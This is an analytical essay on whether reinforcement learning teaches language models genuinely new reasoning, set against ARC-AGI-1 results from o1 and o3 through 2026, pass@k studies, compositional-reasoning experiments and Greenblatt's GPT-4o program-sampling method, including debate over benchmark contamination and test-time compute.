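ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives a starting point of about 40% on the same contest. That is probably the score of the finished DeepSeek-V3, which had ordinary post-training, not the base model. If so, ordinary post-training could also have brought out much of the ability behind the rise from 15.6%.

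The model also came to use a set of reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", five to seven times as often during training, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its responses grew much longer over the same period, so the count doesn't show whether reflection took up a larger share of them. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the late increase.

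In the best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree polynomial, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started again. Guo and colleagues present this as a strategy that the model developed without being taught, which is true in the sense that nobody wrote the strategy into the reward. But the supplement also reports that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore very likely read examples of people and machines correcting themselves. Reinforcement learning made this behavior frequent because it helped the model solve problems.

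ARC Prize tested both DeepSeek models on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which are not published. R1-Zero scored 14% and R1, which also learned from written examples of reasoning, scored 15.8%. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's analysis has no score for the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, or for the finished V3. But the base model can't have scored below zero, so R1-Zero's training added at most 14 percentage points on ARC, compared with 62 on AIME.

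This looks like modest transfer from mathematics and code to an unrelated kind of puzzle, but the training was broader than that. DeepSeek's supplement lists four kinds of reasoning problem:

| Subject | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | exam and competition problems |
| Code | 17,000 | programming contests, with a further 8,000 bugs to fix |
| Science | 22,000 | multiple-choice physics, chemistry and biology |
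| Logic | 15,000 | brain teasers, deduction puzzles, ciphers |

The cipher puzzles gave the model practice at finding rules, because it had to identify a pattern in a cipher and apply it. This also means Chollet's Caesar cipher is no longer a good test of this model. ARC Prize described ARC-AGI-1 as similar to the mathematics and code on which R1-Zero had trained. R1-Zero's 14% score is therefore evidence that the training helps with a puzzle format the model hadn't practised, but not that it helps with an entirely unfamiliar kind of problem. The score is also evidence that the first open recipe left most ARC tasks unsolved, though R1-Zero may have failed some of them because of the text format.

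### New solutions or better odds

The most serious objection to reasoning training, raised by the Skeptic, is that it only makes a model's existing solutions more likely. Ordinary scores can't settle this, because a model that goes from solving a problem once in 20 tries to solving it every time looks just like one that has learned something new. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that 64 independent attempts include a correct one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. A model with a low pass@1 score may therefore already be able to solve the problem, and pass@64 would usually show this.

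Training can push the two measures in opposite directions. Imagine a test with only two problems, where the model becomes perfect at one and gives up on the other:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98% |
| After training | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual problems. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 8B, with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt (k = 1), but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter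 base model's solve rate at k = 128 was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. In a training run the researchers did themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting it at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems on an easier benchmark of school arithmetic, and for five of the six clear cases on AIME. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result. So does the same reversal in programming, where an answer has to pass many tests. The base model's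 correct chains for the hardest AIME problems also tended to be long and to include reflection.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths already existed in the base models. Part of their evidence is that the AIME problems solved by a trained model were nearly a subset of those solved by its base. They also found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, which means the base model predicted their text well. I find the perplexity test much weaker evidence, because it used only two problems and because perplexity averages over every token. Suppose a solution of 5,000 tokens depends on ten decisive ones, and the base model gives each of those a probability of one in ten where the trained model is nearly certain. The base model is then ten billion times less likely to make all ten choices, but the perplexity rises by only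 about half a percent.

The meaning of "existing" is also open to question. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given enough attempts, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024, which is a practical number. But a solver that needs hundreds of attempts also needs someone to pick out the right one, and ARC accepts only two answers. Making a rare success reliable is therefore a large practical gain, though not the one Patel's Believer predicted.

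### Longer training and outside help

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result, and the runs they studied were small by the standards of leading laboratories. One of their programming models started with 7 billion parameters and trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. R1-Zero started with 671 billion parameters and trained for 10,400 steps, although steps vary in size between runs. By November 2025, Sutskever had heard that companies were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. We can't infer what those runs produced from a narrow result about small models.

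Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. Their own experiments suggest that ordinary training still didn't do this for smaller models in 2026. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, then tested them on two years of AIME and a set of 500 competition problems. Standard reinforcement learning barely changed the average pass@256 score, lowering it by 0.5 percentage points. This is a milder version of what Yue and colleagues found.

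They then tried to get around groups in which every attempt fails. They sampled each training problem 256 times to see which ones the model could barely solve and which it couldn't solve at all. They picked ten problems from near each of those two boundaries, trained the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to them, and resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models' average.

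A few dozen worked solutions thus achieved what thousands of unaided problems had not. This supports the explanation that the model had lacked a first success to reward. But it is poor evidence that reinforcement learning can find such successes alone, because the new reasoning came from a teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's chains of thought, raises the whole pass@k curve.

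### Combining familiar skills

Some researchers have tried to settle the argument with artificial tasks, in which they control what a model knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model that knows two string transformations can learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other. In an invented example, f removes the first letter of a word and g reverses the word. Then f(g(cat)) is "ac", while g(f(cat)) is "ta", so a model has to keep track of the order as well as know the operations. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models do acquire new skills by composing old ones in this way.

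*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (ICML 2026) is the best direct reply to Yue and colleagues. The researchers pretrained a network on short chains of rules that replace some symbols with others, so they knew everything in the pretraining data and could check every step the network wrote. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, the network solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the network on its own correct answers helped at first and then levelled off. This kind of fine-tuning makes existing successes more likely. If reinforcement learning did only that, we would expect the two methods to produce more similar results, though reinforcement learning also has the advantage of learning from failures.

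The network did occasionally find these solutions before reinforcement learning, so a critic could still argue that it already had them. But reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to start from, so hardly anything it teaches could count as new by that standard. The more important limitation is that this network works only with symbol-replacement rules.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to mathematics problems, which are closer to ordinary use. It joins two problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second, trains models on these pairs, and tests them on chains of three.

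| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs as well |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are large gains at a depth that the models had never practised, but they may come partly from making fewer mistakes on each step. If the three steps are independent, a score of 40.3% needs 74% accuracy per step and a score of 69.4% needs 89%. A model could improve that much without learning anything new about how to combine problems. The scores are also averages over individual attempts, so we can't use them to compare the models with their base versions at large k.

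Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of models' solutions to the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 4, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, one answer is (3 + 5) × (7 − 4), which splits evenly into two small calculations. With a target of 3, one answer is 7 − (5 − (4 − 3)), in which each calculation sits inside the next. Reinforcement learning helped models solve games with more numbers and use arrangements that had not appeared in training. The models first mastered balanced expressions, like the one for 24, and kept having trouble with expressions nested on the right, like the one for 3, possibly because a model writing from left to right has to write the 7 before it has worked out the rest.

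*OMEGA* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It trained a model on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately, and then tested it on problems that needed both. The model often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but it didn't reliably improve on problems that combined them. When a problem needed a qualitatively different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings even after training.

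*Composition-RL* trained its models to combine problems, whereas *OMEGA* trained its model only on the separate parts. This difference could reconcile their results, since combining may itself be a skill that a model has to practise. The question was still unsettled in September 2026, when *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* set out to compare the two kinds of training and noted that researchers knew little about how they differ. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, another ICML paper from that year, argues that reinforcement learning is particularly good at teaching models to recombine familiar steps in unfamiliar ways, while training on written solutions tends to tie a model to the solutions it has seen.

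In these small settings, reinforcement learning trained models to do a version of the program synthesis that Chollet found missing in the models of 2024. It worked much less well when the models lacked the pieces they needed to build a solution, and an ARC designer can always choose a task that requires pieces a model lacks.

### How widely the training generalizes

Even if reinforcement learning creates new skills, they might be useful only for the kinds of problem on which the model trained. Dario Amodei thinks that training on a broad range of tasks will solve this. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that breadth had solved the same problem in pretraining. GPT-1 didn't generalize well to other kinds of text because OpenAI had trained it on a small, narrow collection, which he remembered as mostly fan fiction. GPT-2 generalized well after training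 on a broad sample of the internet. Amodei recalled giving it a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern with a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that list. He sees reinforcement learning broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

Patel asked why companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use particular office programs if models were becoming able to learn as they work. Amodei answered that the purpose was variety, and that nobody tries to cover every skill, just as nobody tries to cover every possible sentence in pretraining.

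Sutskever gave nearly the opposite interpretation of the same practice. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and illustrated this with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. In his view, models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem there is and then generate more. He also suspected that companies choose training environments with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why a model can do very well on a hard test but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

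Amodei and Sutskever agree on more than this suggests. Amodei concedes that models see trillions of words while people see far fewer, and calls this a genuine puzzle, but guesses that it won't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between human learning and human evolution, which gave people a head start that a randomly initialized network lacks. Sutskever allows that evolution may have given people an edge, but thinks a 15-year-old who knows far less than a model still understands it more deeply. They disagree mainly about what GPT-2 demonstrated. Amodei thinks broad training produced an ability to handle new cases. Sutskever said pretraining's main strengths were the amount of data and the fact that nobody had to choose it. On that view, a model could do well on most requests because its training text contained something similar, and adding reinforcement learning environments would mostly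 fill in one gap at a time.

Neither offered measurements that would decide between these accounts. Amodei said that performance on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks rises steadily with the logarithm of training time, but both accounts predict improvement on the tasks a model trains for. He also said that Anthropic already saw substantial generalization from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. That would help decide between the accounts, and would count against the similar objection from Chollet and his colleagues, but he gave no figures. His little remaining doubt was about the same uncheckable tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

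DeepSeek's published scores are a small and fairly old test. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on problems with checkable answers, while the final R1 also learned from written examples and rewards based on human preferences.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among competitors | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code in several languages | 12.2% | 53.3% |
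| AlpacaEval 2.0, how often a judge prefers its answers | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero did better than four out of five human contestants at competitive programming but could hardly edit an existing program, which sounds much like Sutskever's first student. However, the editing test requires a particular format, and R1-Zero was generally bad at following instructions, so it may have found the right changes but failed to write them in that format. On a test of fixing real software bugs, it solved 43.2%, compared with the final model's 49.2%, though its training had included bug fixing.

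## The jump on ARC-AGI-1 and the two readings of it

In the last four months of 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models raised the best score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks from 14% to 87.5%, counting only language models that worked without outside software. Chollet and the scaling proponents each took the rise as support for their own view.

### From o1-preview to the o3 preview

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compares them with three models that had no reasoning training, using the same prompt for all five.

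| Model | Semi-private tasks | Public tasks | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 18% | 21.2% | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% | 0.3 |
| o1-mini | 9.5% | 12.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% | 1.1 |

o1-preview made an unimpressive start on ARC-AGI-1. It did much better than GPT-4o, but it scored about the same as Claude on the public tasks and took more than ten times as long. ARC Prize concluded that OpenAI's models had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, and that such models would still struggle with problems that need new reasoning.

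The full version of o1 followed in December. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an article in a newsletter about language models, reproduces a list by Mike Knoop in which o1 scores 32% at its high setting and the more expensive o1 Pro scores about 50%. Later that month, OpenAI previewed o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3's results at two levels of computing power that OpenAI chose. A sample is one complete attempt at a task.

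| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The costs are estimates, and ARC Prize has changed them twice. The first estimate for six samples was about $20 a task. In April 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord noticed that it had risen to $200 after ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price, though many people had told him to expect it to fall (Ord, 2025). In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which the table uses. ARC Prize's page still lists $167 a task for the public set with six samples. That is ten times the original figure, which Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high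 score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded as $6,677 for all 400 tasks. ARC Prize probably missed this row in its last update, so the table's figure of $22 is calculated from the row's token count. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task.

Even with 1,024 samples, o3 failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find easy. Large grids may explain part of this, as Bober-Irizar argued.

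### The released o3 and the climb to 98.5%

The o3 released to customers in April 2025 scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort the model answered only 93 of the 100 tasks, but solving the other seven would have raised its score to just 60%. At high effort it answered 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize excluded that run because it covered too few tasks, and warned that the missing ones were probably harder.

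OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview. It could read images, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing power to spend on each task. OpenAI had trained the preview directly on ARC, but not this model. The drop therefore shows how much the December result depended on conditions that ordinary users never had. It doesn't show that the result was wrong.

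Other models soon passed the released o3 at a low price. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports 65.7% for GPT-5 at $0.51 a task and about 68% for xAI's Grok 4 at about $1, both in mid-2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5%, more than the o3 preview scored on the semi-private tasks with 1,024 samples. OpenAI said it cost roughly 390 times less than the preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Based on the current estimate of the preview's price, that is about $12 a task.

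Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% in June 2026. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed ten entries with that score and none higher. They came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included Google's lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ten entries are probably failing the same one or two tasks, which may be ambiguous or contain a mistake. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the fully private tasks scored 97% and 98%, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models from careful people. It can also hardly distinguish the o3 preview from a small model, since Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5% in August 2026, the same as the preview with 1,024 samples.

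These later scores are weaker evidence than the first ones that models can adapt to new puzzles. While testing Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, ARC Prize (2025) found that its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the correct ARC colour codes, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours. The model had evidently recognised the benchmark from the number grids. ARC Prize thinks this kind of familiarity is helping models solve ARC tasks but can't say how much.

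### Chollet's account of o3

In his analysis of the December result for ARC Prize, Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough and said that people would have to update all their intuitions about AI. He explained it using the distinction he had drawn in his June interview with Patel. He said that language models up to GPT-4o could only fetch stored programs and run them, which he now called "memorize, fetch, apply", while the o series could also recombine those programs into a new one.

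He concluded that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these results, and that scaling up the approach used from 2019 to 2023 was not enough. He wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything" and that further progress would come from new ideas.

Chollet said that outsiders could only speculate about how o3 worked, but he suggested that the new idea was to search at test time through possible chains of thought, each of which works as a program written in ordinary language. He thought a second model probably evaluates the candidates and guides the search, perhaps in the way that DeepMind's AlphaZero explores possible moves in a board game. His guess was reasonable, since a system that uses tens of millions of tokens on a small puzzle appears to be exploring many paths.

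Chollet also listed two ways in which o3 fell short of the program search he had long recommended. Its programs were chains of thought in English, which can't be tested by running them on the examples, as Python programs can. Only another model can judge them, and it may judge badly on unfamiliar tasks. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, so it couldn't learn to reason by itself as AlphaZero learns to play. DeepSeek's R1-Zero cast doubt on the second point a month later, because it learned to write chains of thought from rewards alone, although it scored only 14% on ARC.

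### A language model with more reinforcement learning

The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gave a simpler explanation. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, he said that the o models were still "just" language models, trained with reinforcement learning on problems with clear right answers. He attributed o3's lead over o1 to more of this training. A chart from OpenAI's presentation fits his account. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* interprets it as showing that o3's reasoning training used ten times as much computing power as o1's, though the presenters never explained what the axis measured.

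OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) best shows what the additional training did. For an international programming contest, OpenAI had built a special version of o1 with a hand-designed procedure for producing and selecting solutions. An early checkpoint of o3 had no such procedure, but its rating on the contest site Codeforces was 2,724, compared with 2,214 for the special version of o1. It had also developed its own checking method. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the results of the two.

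Reinforcement learning can spread that kind of habit, which needs no separate evaluator. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) makes the general argument. OpenAI had published a chart in which o1's accuracy rises with the computing power it uses to answer, and many readers took this as a sign of a search algorithm with an adjustable depth. The article shows how to draw such a chart for a model that writes only one chain of thought at a time, by sampling many answers to every problem, sorting them into bins by length and plotting each bin's accuracy. Every bin has to include every problem, because difficult problems also lead to long answers. On ARC, the released o3's longest answers were the most likely to be wrong.

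The token counts for the o3 preview also suggest separate attempts. Before Interconnects noticed the published totals, it estimated from the price that o3 had written about 80 million tokens per task, which were in fact spread over 1,024 samples. The estimate had encouraged talk of a new architecture, because it was far more than any model could fit into one chain. On the semi-private tasks, the published totals work out at 55,800 tokens per sample in the cheaper run and 55,700 in the expensive one, so the extra computing power went into more attempts of the same length. On the public tasks, the figures were 46,000 and 23,000, so the attempts didn't get longer there either.

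ARC allows only two answers, so o3 needed a way to choose them from its 1,024 attempts. According to Interconnects, it probably submitted its most common answers, since OpenAI had reported some o1 results that way. Voting like this can work even when most attempts are wrong. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and never repeats a wrong one, the right answer has a 58% chance of appearing at least twice in six attempts and so winning the vote. With 1,024 attempts, it is almost certain to win. Voting fails when the model makes the same mistakes more often than it gets the task right. OpenAI has not said which method it used, so an evaluator model of the kind Chollet imagined could have picked the answers instead.

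The evidence favours the simpler account, although most of it comes from OpenAI. ARC Prize wasn't fully persuaded. In April 2025 it wrote that models with a single chain of thought tended to score no higher than about 30% on ARC-AGI-1, and that o3 might be using an improved sampling method to exceed that, though it called this speculative too.

### How much of Chollet's reading survives

Chollet's negative claim holds up well, since pretrained models had gained so little on ARC-AGI-1 in four years. Scaling proponents who hold the weak version can easily accept that claim. Interconnects quotes Dario Amodei, in a video published on the day of the o3 announcement, saying that the whole reason for scaling models up was that they "weren't smart enough" for reinforcement learning from human feedback. o3 used a different kind of reinforcement learning, but both approaches start with a large pretrained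 model and then train it with rewards.

His statement about architecture is much harder to defend. If McAleese is right, o3 had the same kind of architecture as its predecessors but different training. ARC Prize's judgments are also hard to reconcile. In September it described o1 as still within the "broader paradigm of fitting a curve to a distribution". In December, Chollet wrote that the o series had fixed the basic limitation of language models. If o3 was o1 with ten times the reasoning training, then either o1 already contained the new idea or o3 was still fitting a curve.

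His claim about search depends on what "search" means. A chain of 55,000 tokens can include many proposed rules, tests and changes of direction, and it is fair to call that a search through programs in natural language. But proponents expected reinforcement learning to produce exactly this behaviour. A separate search algorithm running on top of the model would have been a new idea in the stronger sense, but there is no good evidence that o3 had one.

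### The ARC tasks in o3's training

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 300 tasks, 75% of the test's public training set, so ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" on its chart. Critics said this training made the comparison with GPT-4o and o1 unfair. Chollet had said in June that a high score would impress him only if nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test.

An OpenAI researcher replied that the ARC tasks made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no extra fine-tuning for ARC on the final model. Chollet also defended the practice, saying that the public training set was meant for this and that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated additional ARC-style puzzles. The benchmark's documentation supports him, since Chollet and colleagues describe the public tasks there as a way for solvers to learn the format and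 the core knowledge that the hidden tasks assume. Each hidden task is supposed to need a new rule, so practice on 300 others shouldn't reveal it.

The replies answer the charge of cheating better than the question about abstraction. A small share of the training data can have a large effect. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, a few dozen worked solutions achieved what thousands of ordinary problems had not. OpenAI didn't say whether o3 merely read the 300 tasks or practised on them with rewards. Through such practice, the model could have learned how to keep track of rows and columns in a string of digits and which kinds of rule ARC's designers like. Both would raise its score on new ARC tasks without making it better at finding rules elsewhere.

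The obvious test was to run the same model trained without the ARC data. ARC Prize said in December 2024 that it had not yet done so. That statement was still on its page after the price update of December 2025, and no such result has appeared. The nearest substitute is the released o3, which was not trained on ARC data. It scored 53%, 23 points below the preview's score with six samples, but the two models also differ in other ways, so we can't use the gap to measure how much training on those 300 tasks helped.

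The released o3 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o, which shows that a large improvement didn't require direct training on ARC. The full o1 and o1 Pro, which Knoop's list doesn't label as "tuned", had already reached 32% and about 50%. The training data for all these models probably included some ARC tasks from the internet, as ARC Prize said of the released o3, but GPT-4o's data could have included them too, and it scored 5%.

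Another worry is that the semi-private tasks are not completely secret. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that ARC Prize created this set because commercial models run on their developers' servers, and it didn't want to send the fully private tasks there. OpenAI's servers had therefore already received the semi-private puzzles, without their solutions, when ARC Prize tested GPT-4o and o1. There is no evidence that OpenAI took advantage of this. o3 also did slightly worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, as earlier models had.

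### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

Six months before the o3 announcement, an AI safety researcher had already got a high score out of GPT-4o, a model that solved one task in twenty when it answered directly. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes the method:

1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as an image and as several kinds of text, including lists of connected shapes and of the cells that change.
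2. It reasons about the rule and writes a Python program that carries it out. This happens about 5,000 times per task.
3. A computer runs every program on the example pairs. GPT-4o sees what the 12 most promising failures produced and makes about 3,000 attempts to repair them.
4. The programs that reproduce all the examples vote on the answer to the new input.

The method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks with three guesses each, and 48% with two. The standard error was about 5 points. The repairs in step 3 were surprisingly valuable. Without them the score was 37%, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% by sampling alone would have taken 100,000 programs from his best prompt.

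Greenblatt argued that the result was hard to reconcile with Chollet's claims that ARC requires some learning on the spot and that language models do none. GPT-4o had seen each puzzle only in its prompt, yet one of the few thousand programs it wrote was often right, while random Python programs would almost never be right. In Greenblatt's view, either half of ARC requires no learning, or choosing among a few thousand programs is itself the learning, or GPT-4o had learned something from the examples. He thought the last was clearly the most plausible.

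Chollet replied that this was program synthesis, the approach he had been recommending. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, so a search needs intuition about where to look. A language model can supply that intuition, but its guesses are inexact, so the system also needs a symbolic checker, in this case the Python interpreter. One commenter objected that if any use of Python counts, the claim that models need symbolic help has little content. Another said the claim would be disproved if a language model scored high when given the puzzles and asked to return the grids directly.

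o3 did that in December, unless OpenAI was running a checker behind the scenes. Chollet acknowledged the difference when he wrote that o3's programs were instructions in English that a model "executes" by itself. The symbolic checker had turned out not to be essential.

Before o1 was released, Greenblatt had also given a 70% chance that a team of three strong engineers could beat typical online workers on the public evaluation tasks for less than $100 a task. The team would have a year, $10 million of computing power and permission to fine-tune GPT-4o, including by reinforcement learning. Nobody is known to have run that experiment, but the o3 preview's score of 82.8% at about $22 a task is at least the kind of result he expected from reinforcement learning on an existing model.

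### Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute

Greenblatt plotted his score against the number of programs k and found that it followed

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₂ k,

with b equal to about 3 percentage points. Each doubling of k added 3 points, whether it went from 100 programs to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. OpenAI's chart for o1 on mathematics problems had the same shape, and the o3 preview's two scores fit it too, since any two points do. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 takes about 7.4 doublings, so o3 gained 1.6 points per doubling on the semi-private tasks.

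A curve like this doesn't need a sophisticated mechanism. Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks. A model solves ten of them in half its attempts, ten in a quarter, ten in an eighth, and so on down to ten that it solves once in 1,024 attempts. A checker always recognises a correct answer. The expected scores are:

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 |
| 16 | 44 |
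| 64 | 63 |
| 256 | 81 |

From four attempts on, each doubling of the number of attempts adds about nine solved tasks, because the tasks' difficulties are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. This makes the line nearly straight, whether the attempts are careful chains of reasoning or blind guesses. A better model, twice as likely per attempt to solve each of the hard tasks, would have almost the same line, shifted left by one doubling.

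ARC Prize made the same point about o1, saying that any brute-force search produces similar curves. It added that brute force can solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1 without any AI, but that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per task. Ord agrees in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*. His educated guess is that o1 does better than brute force, because otherwise it wouldn't have taken so long to develop, but he finds little support for this in the figures OpenAI shared.

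So the slope can't distinguish reasoning from search. The height of the curve at a small number of attempts is more informative. Greenblatt's best prompt solved 34% of tasks with 2,048 programs, and his fitted line starts at about 10% with eight programs. o3 solved 82.8% of the public tasks with six samples.

o3's samples were much longer, so a comparison by length is fairer. Six of them came to about 280,000 tokens per task. If one of GPT-4o's programs took 500 tokens with its reasoning, which is probably too low, the same number of tokens would buy about 550 programs. Greenblatt's line gives 28% for that many. He later reported 36% from about 256 programs with an updated method, which would bring the figure to around 40%. GPT-4o also had a Python interpreter to eliminate bad programs and an expert who had spent days on its prompts. o3's advantage can't therefore come from the volume of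 text alone. It must have made better proposals, rejected bad ones more accurately, or both, and its practice on the 300 ARC tasks may have helped with either.

### Whether many attempts count as reasoning

Readers of Greenblatt's article had already argued about this. In the comments on the version published by his employer, Redwood Research, one reader wrote that 5,000 programs per solution was more luck than reasoning, and that he would change his mind if the method needed fewer than 500. Greenblatt cited the 36% result from 256 programs, which the reader said shifted his view only a little. Another reader asked whether a random program generator would count as intelligent if it ran long enough. Greenblatt replied to objections of this kind that people also consider several candidates, though fewer, so the difference is one of degree.

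ARC Prize applies nearly the same standard. People seem to see a few possible rules and check them, while a system that needs 100 guesses only looks intelligent. By that standard, the o3 preview with 1,024 samples was a poor model of human reasoning, and the last 12 points of its score deserve less weight than the first 76.

The fall in cost since then counts against the view that these models succeed mainly through large amounts of search. If a high score had required thousands of long attempts, models couldn't have achieved one a year later for about a dollar. In an ARC Prize example from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved a task with 96 reasoning tokens, while the more expensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task, so the longer chain wasn't needed to find the rule. A less flattering explanation for the low cost is that a model that has seen thousands of ARC puzzles may need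 only a few tokens because it recognises the type.

### What the jump settles among the four claims

The jump best supports the claim that reasoning training gives models an ability to adapt. ARC Prize had the most reason to resist that conclusion, but it now accepts that reasoning systems have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", its term for handling problems that stored knowledge doesn't cover. It adds the condition that the underlying model must already know the broader subject. A strong proponent would want to show that models can adapt without that knowledge, but results on ARC-AGI-1 can't show this, because by 2025 every leading model had probably seen a good deal of ARC.

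The jump settles very little about pretraining. OpenAI has not described the base model under o3. Interconnects guessed from the prices that it was two to five times the size of o1's. If so, pretraining may explain some of the improvement that McAleese attributed to reinforcement learning. But Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters judging by its name, matched the o3 preview's best score, so an enormous base model isn't necessary now. It may have been in 2024, when there were no stronger reasoning models to learn from and far less ARC material in circulation.

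o3 received the same strings of digits as GPT-4o and solved most of the puzzles. This weakens the claim about presentation in one respect, because it shows that the text format was never an absolute barrier. Part of o3's gain may still come from better handling of large grids.

The sequence of scores gives some support to the idea that novelty is a matter of degree. OpenAI's models went from 5% to 18%, 32%, about 50% and 76% within a year, and only the last model was labeled "tuned". If the models had gained a missing faculty all at once, their scores should have risen in a single step. But ARC-AGI-1 tasks vary widely in difficulty, and a new faculty that started out weak would also have raised scores gradually, by solving the easy tasks first. Other methods had also become better at the benchmark. When o3 appeared, an ensemble of entries to ARC Prize's contest could already solve 81% of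 the private tasks with a small fraction of o3's computing power.

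## Small solvers that score well without large-scale pretraining

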